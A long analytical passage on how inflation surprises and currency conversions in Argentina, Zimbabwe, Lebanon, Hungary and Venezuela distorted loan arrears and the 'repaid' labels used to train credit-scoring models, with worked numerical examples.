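Borrowing one month later could turn an unexpected gain into an unexpected loss. December's 25% inflation falls within the twelve months after the November loan but not the twelve months after the December loan. The expectations come from a Universidad Torcuato Di Tella survey. All four are round numbers, which suggests a fairly coarse measure, and the banks' own forecasts may have differed.

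The lender's recovery improved even as the default rate rose. The lender would have recovered 53 for every 100 lent in June 2023 if every borrower had repaid, but about 111 for every 100 lent in March 2024 even if a quarter of borrowers had paid nothing. These figures leave out the bank's funding costs, but Argentine banks as a whole remained profitable as arrears rose. The BCRA's April report gives a return on assets of 1.2% over the previous twelve months, down 0.8 percentage points from a year earlier.

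Ex-post real rates reversed in the same way. Mermelstein's figure for personal loans rose from −1,216 percentage points in December 2023 to +36 a year later and +51 in June 2025. The December 2023 figure assumes that one month's inflation continued for a year. Under the same assumption, the exact formula gives a real loss of 84% for the lender. For June 2025, it gives a real rate of about 41%, which is still very expensive for the borrower.

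### How long the arrears took to appear

Mermelstein used local projections on monthly data from January 2016 to April 2026 to estimate how falling inflation affected arrears. This method runs a separate regression for each time horizon. One regression estimates the change in arrears four months after monthly inflation falls by one percentage point, another estimates the change after five months, and so on up to 24 months. The regressions control for recent changes in arrears, economic activity, real wages and the growth of lending. Those for cards and personal loans also control for the real interest rate.

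Mermelstein measured changes in arrears because the level moves very slowly, and two slow-moving series can appear related just because both are trending.

The response peaked after 16 months, at 0.44 percentage points for credit cards and 0.34 for personal loans. By 24 months it was indistinguishable from zero. For household loans as a whole, it peaked after 20 months at 0.37. Mermelstein suggests that people use up their savings and other credit before they stop paying, which would explain the delay.

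A second version of the test replaced the monthly fall in inflation with the difference between the inflation people had expected a year earlier and the inflation that occurred. This explained more of the variation in arrears (42% instead of 33% for credit cards), and the peak again came at about 16 months. That favours the explanation based on surprise. However, the second measure did worse on a check of whether past arrears and economic activity could predict it, so Mermelstein kept the first as the main specification.

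Monthly inflation fell by 23.3 percentage points in all. Multiplying that by Mermelstein's coefficient of 0.44 gives a rise of about 10 points in credit-card arrears, close to the actual 10.7. But the match is weak evidence for the coefficient, since Mermelstein estimated it largely from the same episode.

The timing fits less well, because about 20 points of the 23-point fall in inflation came in the first six months, by June 2024. If the effect on cards and personal loans fades within 24 months, most of it should have disappeared by mid-2026. Yet arrears on both were at their highest in the sample in April 2026, at 12.5% for cards and 14.9% for personal loans. Mermelstein replies that the disinflation was a series of monthly falls with overlapping effects, but the falls after June 2024 add up to only about three points. Either something else was keeping arrears high or the estimates for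 the longest horizons are too imprecise to rely on. Mermelstein advises caution about those estimates, which rest on fewer than 100 monthly observations.

Mortgages provide a comparison because most new ones are indexed. Their balances rise with prices, so a fall in inflation does not make them heavier in the same way. Mortgage arrears rose only from 1.2% to 1.5%, and the estimated response was 10 to 15 times smaller than for consumer credit. Indexation probably explains part of the difference, but mortgage borrowers also risk losing their homes. Many of them were also new and had had little time to fall behind. The BCRA counted almost 39,800 new indexed-mortgage borrowers in the year to April 2026. Car loans might have helped separate the effect of indexation from that of collateral, but the official category mixes fixed-rate and indexed contracts, so Mermelstein left it out.

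The paper is a preliminary draft about one disinflation in one country, and its data are totals for each type of loan. Mermelstein concludes that the damage is concentrated among people who borrowed before expectations adjusted. Testing that conclusion would require actual default rates for loans made in different months, but the loans in the table above are hypothetical.

### What the old repayment histories measured

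In a speech on 29 April 2026 (*Finance, economics and investments*), central bank president Bausili (2026) said that inflation used to eat away the last instalments of a peso loan but no longer did so. He said banks had to rebuild their databases and their customers' credit histories, and had made the first wave of new loans more or less "blindly".

The shrinking of the last instalments could mislead a scoring model. Suppose a borrower has a one-year loan with equal monthly instalments, and the first takes 30% of the borrower's wage. The borrower can spare only 15% of it each month but also has savings worth 60% of a month's wage, which keep pace with wages.

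If wages rise 10% a month, the instalment falls below 15% of the wage by the ninth payment, and the savings cover the shortfall until then, so the borrower makes all twelve payments on time. If wages rise 2% a month, the instalment still takes 24% of the wage at the twelfth payment, and the savings run out at the fifth. The two borrowers would look identical to the bank on the day of the application.

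The label "repaid" is correct in the first case, but it measures the ability to keep up with a payment that is getting easier to afford. A model trained on many such cases would overestimate how many similar applicants could keep up with a payment that stays hard to afford, which is an example of concept drift.

Most people who borrow from Argentine banks are registered employees, and Mermelstein notes that unions renegotiate their pay repeatedly, with a lag behind prices. While inflation was high, each raise made old instalments easier to pay, but the raises got smaller as inflation fell.

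The arrears ratio for 2023 also made borrowers look safer than they were. Suppose a bank has 100 million pesos in loans, 4 million of them in arrears. Prices double, and new lending doubles the loan book in pesos. If the bad loans stay at 4 million, the ratio falls from 4% to 2% without any borrower catching up on payments. The new lending changes the bank's ratio but not the label on any existing loan, yet a manager could easily read the lower ratio as evidence that the scoring model was working.

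Lenders' scoring models are not public, so the extent to which these effects misled them can only be inferred. Some banks may have discounted the old histories or relied mainly on proof of income. Others had few histories to learn from, since bank credit to the private sector had been less than 4% of GDP. Bausili's description fits a shortage of records at least as well as it fits misleading records.

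Mermelstein and Bausili disagree about what caused the arrears. Mermelstein attributes them mainly to the mechanical effect of the inflation surprise, not to a failure to assess borrowers. If so, customers with long and spotless records should have fallen behind too, whereas if the banks lent blindly, the arrears should be concentrated among customers they hardly knew. The BCRA's register of individual debtors could help to separate the two explanations, ideally with the date and term of each loan.

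### Interest rates, wages and new borrowers

Argentines bought dollars heavily before the October 2025 elections, and interest rates rose. Bausili said this shock had made the banks' learning process harder, and he dated the increase in arrears to the second half of that year. Company arrears partly support his account, because they fell during the first sixteen months of disinflation and then rose alongside household arrears. This suggests a shared cause, such as higher rates or a weaker economy.

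Higher rates hurt people who have to borrow again, including those who borrow to pay an old debt, but they do not change the instalments on an existing fixed-rate loan. The central bank's vice-president, Wladimir Werning, acknowledged that expensive refinancing had helped keep household arrears high, according to GDA's *La mora de las familias bajó por segundo mes consecutivo* (2026), an article from the newspaper La Nación. The rate shock may therefore explain why arrears stayed high into 2026, when Mermelstein's estimates imply they should have been easing.

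Expensive new loans may have added to defaults even when borrowers knew the real rate in advance. Mermelstein argues that lenders and borrowers can take a known real rate into account when they agree on a loan. However, someone already short of money may accept a real rate of 41% and still be unable to pay it.

Economists at Banco Provincia, the Buenos Aires provincial bank, put more weight on weak incomes. They argue that borrowing softened the effect of falling real wages on household spending, mainly in 2024, and that arrears are unlikely to fall widely without a sustained wage recovery. El Cronista reported that household debt to banks and other lenders had reached 1.33 months of average income by September 2025. *Bancos pasan créditos morosos al ítem “fuera de balance”* (Premici, 2026) cites research by the Instituto Argentina Grande, which found that more than a quarter of households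 were borrowing to get through the month. The number borrowing both from lenders and from people they knew had risen from about 231,000 in mid-2023 to 607,000.

Weak incomes overlap with Mermelstein's explanation, because disinflation makes a fixed debt harder to pay partly by slowing wage growth. But a household whose wage has fallen behind prices is poorer whether or not it has a loan. Mermelstein's control for real wages is approximate and covers only the previous month, so it probably does not distinguish well between this loss of real income and the heavier debt burden caused by disinflation.

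Higher utility prices are a less likely explanation for most of the rise in arrears. Bausili mentioned increases between January and March 2026, by which time household arrears had already more than tripled. Those increases may have added to the pressure in 2026, and earlier ones could also have mattered, but it is impossible to tell how much from the arrears figures alone.

Rapid lending to unfamiliar customers is a stronger candidate explanation for the rise in defaults. Bausili said that banks' exposure to the private sector doubled after December 2023 and that when credit expanded, "delinquency appeared". IntelliNews' *Argentina's banks are lending again. Now comes the hard part* also describes banks discovering how borrowers behave once consumer loans are widely available. The much higher arrears at non-bank lenders suggest that the choice of customers matters too, but they do not show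 how much disinflation raised arrears at those lenders.

Credit growth could also explain some of the 16-month delay. A new loan cannot be 90 days late in its first three months, so a lending boom initially lowers the arrears ratio and raises it only as the loans age. Mermelstein controls for loan growth in the previous month, which would not remove an effect that builds over a year or more.

The inflation surprise was very probably one of the main causes of the rise in defaults. It was large and came before the rise, and repayment worsened far more on fixed-rate consumer loans than on indexed mortgages. But the national totals cannot show how much of the rise the surprise caused, and at least one of the other causes also seems necessary to explain the high arrears of 2026.

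### Fewer arrears, or fewer loans counted as late?

Household arrears fell from 12.94% in July 2026 to 12.81% in August and 12.20% in September. The central bank attributed the September improvement partly to some banks moving more bad loans off their balance sheets and many refinancing customers' debts. Both can lower arrears without borrowers catching up on their payments.

Moving an unrecoverable loan off the balance sheet removes it from both bad loans and total loans. If a bank has 1,000 equal loans, 128 of them in arrears, and moves ten of the bad ones, it has 118 bad loans out of 990. Its arrears ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.9% even though no borrower has repaid anything. Banks would have had to move loans worth about 0.7% of household credit to produce all of September's fall this way. In the explanation Premici quotes, the central bank mentions growing transfers by a group of banks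 but gives no amount.

Writing off a loan that nobody expects to recover is normal accounting, although Premici's headline accuses the banks of camouflaging bad debts. The central bank itself disclosed the effect, and had already mentioned such transfers in its June report. Write-offs need not affect a scoring model, as long as the lender keeps the written-off loans in its training data as defaults. If the lender trains only on loans still on its books, the worst outcomes disappear from the sample.

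Refinancing can change the label on an individual loan. A bank may extend the term or lower the instalments for a customer who is 60 days late, so the customer never reaches 90 days. El Cronista describes banks refinancing this way to help customers keep paying while incomes lag behind credit. iProUP's *La morosidad se disparó al nivel más alto en 21 meses* (2026), citing the central bank, reports that 115,000 customers in arrears refinance each month.

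Perfil reported that refinanced loans made up 3.9% of household credit in September, compared with an average of 1% over the previous ten years. They also made up 24.1% of loans in arrears. Since loans in arrears were 12.2% of household credit, refinanced loans in arrears were about 2.9% of it. The remaining refinanced loans, about 1% of household credit, were counted as performing. Even if all of those borrowers were really in default, the arrears ratio would rise only to about 13.2%.

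So refinancing could account for all of the recent improvement but only a small part of the overall level. Some of these customers will also repay under the new terms, and for them refinancing will have prevented a default rather than just concealed one.

Other indicators suggest that fewer people were falling behind. According to GDA, the consultancy 1816 found that the share of debt up to 90 days late had dropped to 2.52%, its lowest in more than a year, and that the arrears ratio had fallen at each of the twelve largest household lenders. The central bank also estimates a probability of default, meaning the share of performing credit that goes into arrears within three months. For households and firms together, it fell from 2.6% in June to 2% in September.

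Moving old bad loans off the balance sheet does not directly improve either indicator, because both cover loans that are not yet seriously overdue. But refinancing can improve both, since it gives new payment schedules to people who were about to miss payments. The evidence therefore suggests some real improvement, but its size is uncertain. Following the refinanced customers for another year would show how many had recovered.

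A lender retraining its model in the meantime has to decide how to label them. Suppose a customer owes 100,000 pesos on a loan at 68%, the average personal-loan rate in April 2026, and the bank agrees to accept 130,000 in a year's time. Discounted at the original 68%, that payment is worth about 77,000 pesos today, a loss of 23%. The loan would immediately count as a default under the definition used by the Danish lender Nykredit, which includes any restructuring that costs at least 1% of a loan's present value. Under a rule based only on days late on the new schedule, the customer would count as a good borrower if they made the payment on time.

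## Zimbabwe and Lebanon: dollar debts repaid in a collapsing currency

Many debts in Zimbabwe and Lebanon were in US dollars, unlike the debts in Germany and Argentina, which stayed fixed in local money as its value changed. Lending in dollars should have protected lenders when the local currency fell, but the authorities in both countries then let borrowers repay in local currency at rates far from the market rate. Lenders recovered a fraction of what they had lent because the unit of the debt changed after they signed the contract.

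### Zimbabwe's one-to-one conversion

Zimbabwe abandoned its own currency in 2008, after hyperinflation, and adopted the US dollar. From 2016 the government ran large deficits, and the central bank, the Reserve Bank of Zimbabwe, financed them by creating money. Banks recorded the new balances as US dollars but restricted withdrawals. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in *Zimbabwe 2019 Article IV Consultation* (2020) that the black-market premium for cash dollars had reached about 300% by early 2019. A dollar in a Zimbabwean bank account was therefore worth about 25 cents in cash.

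Statutory Instrument 33, a presidential regulation, took effect on 22 February 2019. It turned these balances into a new currency, the RTGS dollar, named after the banks' electronic payment system. Under section 4(1)(d), every asset and liability expressed in US dollars immediately before that date became the same number of RTGS dollars. The regulation exempted foreign loans and obligations, and ringfenced foreign-currency accounts known as nostro accounts. The market would set the exchange rate for later transactions. Kubatana's *Update on Acts, Monetary Policy and Government Gazette* (2019) explained that ordinary bank balances converted on the same terms as debts.

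Because the rate was one to one, no number in a domestic loan file had to change. A borrower who owed 10,000 on 21 February still owed 10,000 the next day, and a payment of 10,000 cleared the debt.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Zimbabwe's *Zambezi Gas Zimbabwe (Private) Limited v N.R. Barber (Private) Limited* (2020). It concerned a trade debt, but the same rule covered bank loans. In June 2018 the High Court had ordered Zambezi Gas to pay N.R. Barber US$3,885,000, plus interest and costs, for services. Zambezi Gas lost its appeal in May 2019 and eight days later deposited about 4.14 million RTGS dollars. The High Court accepted a market rate of 3.5 RTGS dollars to the US dollar, which made the deposit worth about US$1.18 million, or 29% of the debt. Barber demanded the rest and told the sheriff to seize property.

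The High Court sided with Barber, holding that a debt dating from June 2018 had not been valued "immediately before" February 2019, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had meant to alter court orders. The Supreme Court reversed this on 20 January 2020. Chief Justice Luke Malaba read "immediately before" as referring to the state of the debt just before the conversion, regardless of its age. He found nothing in the regulation that exempted court-ordered debts, and Parliament had since passed an Act that expressly included them. Barber's lawyers asked for enough RTGS dollars to leave their client as well off as it would have been without the conversion. Malaba answered that the converted debt had a set legal value, so no exchange rate could apply to it. In 1923, by contrast, German judges had let good faith override the face amount of a mortgage.

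Neither company had challenged whether the regulation was constitutional, so the judges decided only what it meant. Barber then sought leave to appeal or to go to the Constitutional Court, according to Mining Zimbabwe's *Mining firm challenges U.S.$-RTGs court Ruling*. The exemption for foreign obligations also led to litigation in *Breastplate Service (Private) Limited v Cambria Africa Plc* (2020), over whether the buyer of a Zambian company owed the rest of the price in US dollars or local currency.

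Debtors had a good argument, because the regulation had converted their savings too. A firm with 4 million dollars in the bank on 21 February had 4 million RTGS dollars the next day. If it also owed 4 million, and that debt had stayed in US dollars, it would have needed 14 million RTGS dollars to pay and could have failed despite being otherwise solvent. But some of the debts were older than the debased bank money. Zambezi Gas had owed Barber since 2014, two years before the large deficits returned. ZimLive reported lawyers' warnings that the judgment made Zimbabwe a "hard sell" to creditors.

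The government was among the likely winners. Its domestic debt was 37% of GDP, and Business Times' *Zim sitting on debt time bomb* (2020) said the ruling could significantly lower that figure. In The Herald, Moyo called the judgment a lifeline for the national football association and the club Highlanders, whose debts came to nearly $10 million when creditors used the market rate. Suppliers and savers were the obvious losers. Banks were in between, because the regulation converted most of their loans and deposits together but left some of their foreign liabilities in US dollars. IMF staff estimated the resulting shortfall of foreign-currency assets at up to 45% of the banks' capital. The government promised to compensate the banks.

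### Fewer bad loans during a deep recession

Zimbabwe's economy shrank by 11.7% over 2019 and 2020, according to IMF (2022), while banks reported fewer and fewer bad loans. The non-performing-loan ratios below come from the Reserve Bank's *Monetary Policy Statement February 2022* (2022). The last column gives the value of a converted US$100 debt paid at face value on each date.

| End of year | Non-performing loans | Annual inflation | Local dollars per US$ | Value of the payment |
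|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.92% | 42% | 3.5 | (before conversion) |
| 2019 | 1.75% | 521% | 16.8 | US$5.95 |
| 2020 | 0.31% | about 360% | about 82 | US$1.22 |
| 2021 | 0.94% | 61% | 108.7 | US$0.92 |

The 2020 inflation figure is from January 2021, and the 2020 exchange rate is implied by the Reserve Bank's figures for foreign-currency deposits. Inflation had peaked at 837% in July 2020. The payments were probably worth less than the table shows, because black-market rates were weaker than official ones.

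The Reserve Bank called loan quality satisfactory and said that banks had continued to improve their credit-risk systems, but the ratio fell by a factor of 22 mainly because total lending grew almost twentyfold in a shrinking currency. Lending rose from 4.2 billion local dollars at the end of 2018 to 82.4 billion two years later. Multiplying the ratio by total lending shows that bad loans fell only about an eighth over the same period, from about 292 million to 255 million. Much of the growth in lending came from the falling exchange rate rather than new credit, since loans still owed in US dollars were worth more local dollars each time the rate fell.

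However, borrowers did find their old debts easier to pay. Prices rose more than twentyfold over those two years, so if new borrowers had been falling behind at the earlier rate, the stock of bad loans would have grown enormously in local dollars. The IMF attributed the better loan performance partly to falling real debt payments in 2019. It also cited sales of bad loans to ZAMCO, a state-backed company, between 2015 and 2018. Given those dates, the sales probably explain more of the earlier fall in the share of bad loans, from 10.8% in 2015 to 6.9% in 2018. ZAMCO had bought $1.13 billion of bad debts by the end of 2019, according to eBusiness Weekly.

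The ratio tripled to 0.94% in 2021 as inflation came down. This resembles Argentina's experience, although the ratio was still very low and the pandemic may have contributed.

### Lebanon's official exchange rate

Lebanon kept dollar debts in dollars but let many borrowers repay them in lira at an obsolete exchange rate. Depositors began pulling money out of the country's banks before the crisis broke in late 2019, and the government defaulted on its foreign bonds in March 2020. By early 2023 the lira had lost about 98% of its market value, according to the IMF's *Lebanon 2023 Article IV Consultation* (2023). The central bank, Banque du Liban (BDL), still kept the official rate at 1,507.5 lira to the dollar until February 2023.

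Banks also stopped paying out most dollar deposits. Lebanese people call these trapped deposits "lollars", and call cash or newly transferred money "fresh" dollars. Lebanon Businessnews reported that depositors who wanted their money out took losses that reached 85–90%.

BDL's Circular 568, issued on 26 August 2020, required banks to accept lira at the official rate for housing, personal and other retail loans in foreign currency. Melki Law Firm's *New BDL Circular on Loan repayment in LBP* (2020) lists residence in Lebanon among the conditions. Al Safa News adds that the borrower could not have a foreign-currency account at the lending bank, so a borrower who kept dollars in cash at home could still qualify. It gives the original limits as $800,000 for a housing loan and $100,000 for other personal loans.

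Companies had to repay foreign currency loans as their contracts specified, according to Lebanon Businessnews' *Foreign currency corporate loans to be repaid as contract, not lira*, and associations of traders and industrialists objected. In practice, many companies also repaid cheaply, either with their own trapped deposits or by buying someone else's at a discount and paying the bank with a lollar cheque. A company that bought lollars at 15 cents each could repay a $1 million debt for $150,000.

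Suppose a household owes $100,000 on a home loan and pays it off in lira. The first three rows of the table use average market rates from Blominvest Bank's *Estimate of Losses Incurred by Banks on Loan Paybacks* (2024). The last row uses a repayment rate of 15,000 lira to the dollar and a market rate of 89,500, both reported by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI.

| Period | Repayment rate | Market rate | Lira paid | Cost at the market rate |
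|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2019 – Dec 2020 | 1,507.5 | 6,705 | 151 million | $22,500 |
| Dec 2020 – Dec 2021 | 1,507.5 | 16,820 | 151 million | $9,000 |
| Dec 2021 – Dec 2022 | 1,507.5 | 30,315 | 151 million | $5,000 |
| After the official rate changed | 15,000 | 89,500 | 1.5 billion | $16,800 |

A borrower who waited from 2020 to 2022 to repay cut the cost by more than three-quarters, but one who waited until the official rate changed paid over three times what repayment cost in 2022.

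For a borrower paid in lira, the official rate could determine whether they repaid or defaulted. A worker earning 3 million lira a month with a monthly instalment of $600 would owe about 900,000 lira at the official rate, or 30% of the wage, the same as before the crisis. At the average market rate for 2021, the instalment would have been 10 million lira, more than three times the wage. A borrower with an income in fresh dollars could have bought the 900,000 lira at that market rate for only about $54.

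### Who paid for the cheap repayments

According to Blominvest Bank, when a household settled under the circular, BDL in effect bought the loan. It took the lira and credited the lender's dollar account at BDL with the loan's full dollar amount. But those dollars were also trapped, and the lender still owed real dollars to its depositors. On paper, a $100,000 loan had become a $100,000 deposit at the central bank, so even a lender that recorded the dollar value recovered on each loan, instead of just "repaid", would have seen 100% recovery unless it used the market exchange rate.

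When a company instead used $1 million of lollar deposits to cancel a $1 million loan, the bank's assets and liabilities fell equally. Whoever had sold the company those deposits at a discount took an immediate loss. The remaining depositors lost a borrower who might have paid in real money, so they relied more on the bank's frozen claims on BDL.

Blominvest Bank estimates that banks lost about $15.6 billion on loan repayments from September 2019 to December 2022. It values the fall in all resident loans at both the official and market exchange rates, and the difference is $33 billion. About 70% of loans were in dollars, so it reduces this to $23 billion, then subtracts $7.4 billion for deposits that companies gave up to cancel their debts. The estimate comes from a bank's research unit and depends heavily on rough assumptions, such as applying the 70% share to every kind of loan, but it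 is close to an IMF estimate that borrowers received an implicit subsidy of up to $15 billion.

In Lebanon, dollar loans to the private sector totalled about $38 billion in October 2019. By July 2024 borrowers had repaid $32 billion of that in lira or lollars, according to banks' association figures cited in Abou Zeid and Jaroudi's *Banking crisis continues* (2024). Lebanon Businessnews puts the part repaid in lira at about $22 billion. That is more than all household loans in September 2019, about $20 billion at the official rate, so either many companies also paid in lira or the figure is too high.

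### Attempts to recover the gains

In July 2024 Lebanon's Finance Ministry set tax rules for people who had repaid dollar loans in anything other than fresh dollars. Officials have since proposed going further. Wassim Mansouri, a former acting governor of BDL, suggested a one-time tax of 15–17% on the gains from large commercial loans, with an exemption for housing and consumer loans. The current governor, Karim Souaid, backed a law that would make borrowers pay the whole difference between what they owed and what their repayments were worth, according to Kataeb's *Central Bank Governor Backs Law to Recover Billions from Loan Repayments*, an article on a Lebanese political party's website. The article cites estimates that the law could recover $15–20 billion.

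Alain Aoun, a member of parliament's finance committee, gave the example of a borrower who owed $100 million and paid $10 million. Mansouri's tax would take at most about $15 million of the $90 million gain, while Souaid's law would take all of it.

Depositors' money had funded the loans, so supporters of recovery see the gains as money owed to depositors. Fadi Khalaf, the secretary-general of the banks' association, told LBCI that borrowers had become wealthy while depositors had become poor. His members have a financial interest in this argument, since any money recovered from borrowers reduces the losses left for banks to cover.

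The constitutional lawyer Said Malek told the newspaper Nidaa al-Watan that people who repaid under the rules of the time had cleared their debts. Courts had supported that view, he said, though some recent rulings had moved away from it. He expected the Constitutional Council to strike down a law that penalised these borrowers retroactively, but thought an exceptional law might survive if parliament framed it as a response to an unprecedented collapse.

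The case for recovery is much stronger against an investor with dollar income than against a worker paid in lira, who could not have kept up with the original terms. Mansouri and Aoun both favour some form of threshold based on loan size, but this separates the two kinds of borrower only roughly.

Any such measure needs parliament's approval. Aoun wanted to include one in the "financial gap" law, a bill to divide the banking system's losses. Parliament had begun studying the bill by June 2026 (Ishac, 2026, *مشروع قانون الفجوة المالية ينتظر تشريحه أمام المجلس النيابي*). In August it amended a separate law on winding up or restructuring failed banks, and the IMF welcomed the changes (Gulf Times, 2026, *IMF welcomes Lebanon bank law changes as 'major step'*). President Joseph Aoun then challenged an article of that law before the Constitutional Council (Fitzgerald, 2026, *IMF to assess potential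 changes to Lebanon's bank resolution law*). It was still undecided who would bear the losses in mid-September, when Khalifa (2026) wrote *من إصلاح المصارف إلى الفجوة.. من سيدفع خسائر الأزمة؟* ("From bank reform to the gap: who will pay for the crisis losses?").

### What a model would learn about borrowers

Lebanon's rules could make a repaid loan worth less than a similar defaulted one even within the same year, since they gave some borrowers a discount of more than 90% and others none. Suppose three people each owed $50,000 in 2021:

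| Borrower | Payment | Label | Value at the market rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident who qualifies under Circular 568 | 75 million lira | repaid | $4,500 |
| Non-resident who pays in fresh dollars | $50,000 | repaid | $50,000 |
| Non-resident who pays half in fresh dollars, then stops | $25,000 | defaulted | $25,000 |

The defaulter returned more than five times as much as the resident who repaid, yet a model could predict these labels perfectly and rank the resident higher. Zimbabwe's exemption for foreign loans had a similar effect. At the end of 2019, a firm that repaid US$100 to a foreign lender paid about 17 times as much as one that repaid a converted US$100 debt to a domestic lender.

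A model trained on Lebanese records would probably also learn misleading associations between borrower characteristics and repayment, because some characteristics indicated eligibility for the official rate. Earning lira while owing dollars is normally a serious risk, because the debt becomes harder to repay whenever the lira falls. Under the circular, a falling lira made the debt cheaper to clear, so many such borrowers would appear in the records as people who repaid early. Having no dollar account could look like a good sign for the same reason, although dollar savings ordinarily make a borrower safer.

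Late payment would also be hard to interpret. A borrower who could not find even $5,000 to clear a $100,000 debt was probably in severe difficulty. But while the lira was falling, a borrower with plenty of money could gain by delaying, and both would get the same label.

A lender in Zimbabwe would face a shortage of defaults. At a default rate of 0.31%, it would need almost half a million loans to collect the 1,500 defaults that model builders traditionally want. The 0.31% is a non-performing loan ratio, which measures the value of loans rather than their number, so the lender might need more or fewer loans than this, but few banks in a country of that size could assemble such a sample. A model fitted to fewer defaults would mostly learn that nearly everyone repays.

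Many of the people who repaid at a discount had paid reliably before the crisis and might do so again, but their crisis-era entries are evidence only that they could pay the discounted amount. Lebanese banks began offering dollar loans again in 2025, on strict terms. Several asked car buyers for at least 30% of the price up front, according to *Bank loans are back in Lebanon* (Fayad and Jaroudi, 2025). A bank that scored applicants on the 2020–2022 records would be relying on debts that many households had cleared for 5 to 22 cents on the dollar.

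## Indexed and foreign-currency loans in Argentina, Venezuela and Hungary

The balance of an indexed loan follows a price index or an exchange rate instead of staying fixed in local currency. Lenders use indexed and foreign-currency loans so that "repaid" still means they got back the value they lent, whatever happens to the local currency. Lebanon's dollar loans didn't achieve this because the authorities let borrowers pay in lira at an obsolete exchange rate. In Argentina, Venezuela and Hungary, the lender's claim mostly kept its value, but borrowers' wages did not always keep up with what they owed.

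### How an Argentine UVA mortgage works

Argentina introduced UVA loans in April 2016, copying a Chilean system of inflation-linked credit, according to El Marplatense's *Créditos UVA*. The UVA (Unidad de Valor Adquisitivo) is a unit of account whose peso price changes daily. Gobierno de Argentina's *Preguntas frecuentes* explains that it follows the CER, an index the central bank calculates from consumer prices.

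Banco Hipotecario's customer guide, *Preguntas Frecuentes*, explains how its UVA loans work. The bank converts the loan into UVAs on the day the borrower signs and expresses each instalment as a number of UVAs. Each month, the borrower pays that number multiplied by the UVA's price on the day of payment.

Let U₀ be the UVA's price at signing and Uₜ its price in month t. A loan of L pesos becomes N = L/U₀ units. With a monthly interest rate r and n equal instalments, each instalment is

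a = N × r / [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

units, so the borrower pays a × Uₜ pesos. Adjusted for prices, that payment is worth a × Uₜ × P₀/Pₜ. If the UVA rises in step with the price level, this equals a × U₀ in every month. Full repayment then returns the same real value under 200% inflation as under 30%.

The interest rate on a UVA loan only has to cover the real return, because the balance already rises with inflation. The rate on a conventional mortgage also has to cover expected inflation, which makes the first instalments very high. For a 15-year loan of 1.5 million pesos, El Marplatense puts the first instalment at about 8,000 pesos with a UVA loan and 20,000 with a conventional one. The 8,000 figure is probably too low, since even an interest-free loan would cost 8,333 pesos a month. At 5% real interest, the UVA instalment would be about 11,900 pesos, still far below 20,000.

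Suppose a household borrows 10 million pesos for 20 years at 5% real interest when a UVA costs 100 pesos. It owes 100,000 UVAs and pays 660 UVAs a month. Prices then rise 50% a year, but its wage rises only 35%.

| | At signing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a UVA (pesos) | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| Monthly instalment (pesos) | 66,000 | 99,000 | 148,500 |
| Instalment at signing-date prices | 66,000 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
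| Monthly wage (pesos) | 264,000 | 356,400 | 481,140 |
| Instalment as a share of the wage | 25% | 28% | 31% |
| Balance owed (pesos) | 10 million | 14.6 million | 21.1 million |

The lender receives the real value it contracted for. The household has never missed a payment and owes fewer UVAs than it borrowed, but its debt has grown from 38 months' wages to 44. Many Argentine families had a similar experience. El Marplatense reports that within months their instalments and balances had risen far more than wages, and they had to refinance.

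Indexation makes the problem easier for a lender to detect. Inflation can erode the value of a fixed-rate loan without changing the default record, but when wages fall behind the UVA, more borrowers default. A lender can correct for this concept drift by retraining, but only after some borrowers have stopped paying.

### Who carries the wage risk

Argentina's central bank tried several ways of dividing this risk. At first, lenders had to let borrowers extend the loan if the instalment rose more than 10% above what it would have been had the debt followed a national wage index, according to the official gazette, Boletín Oficial. The extension could be up to 25% of the original term, according to El Cronista's *Cuál es la letra chica de los nuevos créditos hipotecarios indexados*. If the household in the example earns the average wage, it qualifies after a year. Adding five years cuts its instalment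 from 28% of the wage to 24%, but the household pays about 10% more UVAs over the life of the loan. The lender keeps its claim in real terms but waits longer for the money.

From June 2019, the rules in BCRA's *Política de crédito* (2019) let lenders offer a cap instead, which limited the instalment to 10% above the wage-indexed amount without lengthening the loan. After two years, the household would pay about 132,300 pesos, or 89% of the contracted 148,500. Unless the lender recovered the rest some other way, an on-time payment would again be worth less than the lender had contracted for.

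During the pandemic, the government held instalments at their March 2020 amount until the end of January 2021, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Ratifican que las cuotas de préstamos UVA siguen congeladas* (2020). The unpaid differences remained denominated in UVAs and moved to the end of the loan.

The central bank later dropped the requirement to offer these options, according to the banking association ADEBA's *Circular OPRAC 1-1238*. Noticias del 6 reported that the new rules instead required lenders to check in advance that borrowers could afford higher instalments, since their incomes might not keep up with the UVA. Borrowers now carried more of that risk. Mermelstein suggests that a gap between wages and the index may explain why mortgage arrears rose slightly after 2023.

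### Venezuela's credit unit

Venezuela tied loans to the exchange rate instead of consumer prices. From October 2019, the central bank required banks to express commercial loans in a credit unit whose value in bolívares follows the official dollar rate. A firm that borrows 1,000 units owes 1,000 units plus interest, so if the price of a dollar doubles, the debt in bolívares doubles too.

This protects the loan's dollar value at the official rate, but not necessarily its purchasing power in Venezuela. If the dollar doubles in price while local prices triple, full repayment buys only two-thirds of what the original loan could buy. A shop that sets its prices in dollars could repay such a loan fairly easily, but a business whose bolívar income lags behind the dollar would see payments take a growing share of its income, like the Argentine household.

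The unit made lending less risky for banks, but it did not give them more money to lend. Pestana and Areyan (2025) say in *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* that high reserve requirements, which oblige banks to set aside part of their deposits, prevented banks from issuing new credit cards. Indexation would not have removed that constraint, so it is hard to tell how much the unit changed the volume of lending.

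### A card-limit model trained on a committee's decisions

Hyperinflation had also eroded the value of the credit limits on cards that Venezuelans already held. At the bank Venezolano de Crédito, where Pestana works, the average limit in the study's data was about 1,464 bolívares, or roughly $30. Every two weeks, a committee considers a randomly selected group of cardholders for a higher limit. It first sets a single percentage increase, then decides who gets it. As the number of cards recovered, the bank wanted to automate the decision about who gets the increase.

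Pestana and Areyan collected 10,000 decisions from September 2019 to September 2024, of which 7,454 were approvals. Each record had 13 attributes, including the current limit, the age of the account and a credit agency's rating. They left out the customer's age and gender. They trained neural networks and XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees, to predict whether the committee would approve an increase.

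Their training was cost-sensitive: it minimised the total cost of mistakes instead of the number. If the model approved a client whom the committee had refused, they counted the client's entire new limit as lost. If it refused a client whom the committee had approved, they counted one minimum payment plus an administrative cost. For example, if the new limit is 2,250 bolívares and a wrong refusal costs 60, approval has the lower expected cost only when the probability that the committee would approve is above 2,250/(2,250 + 60), or about 97%.

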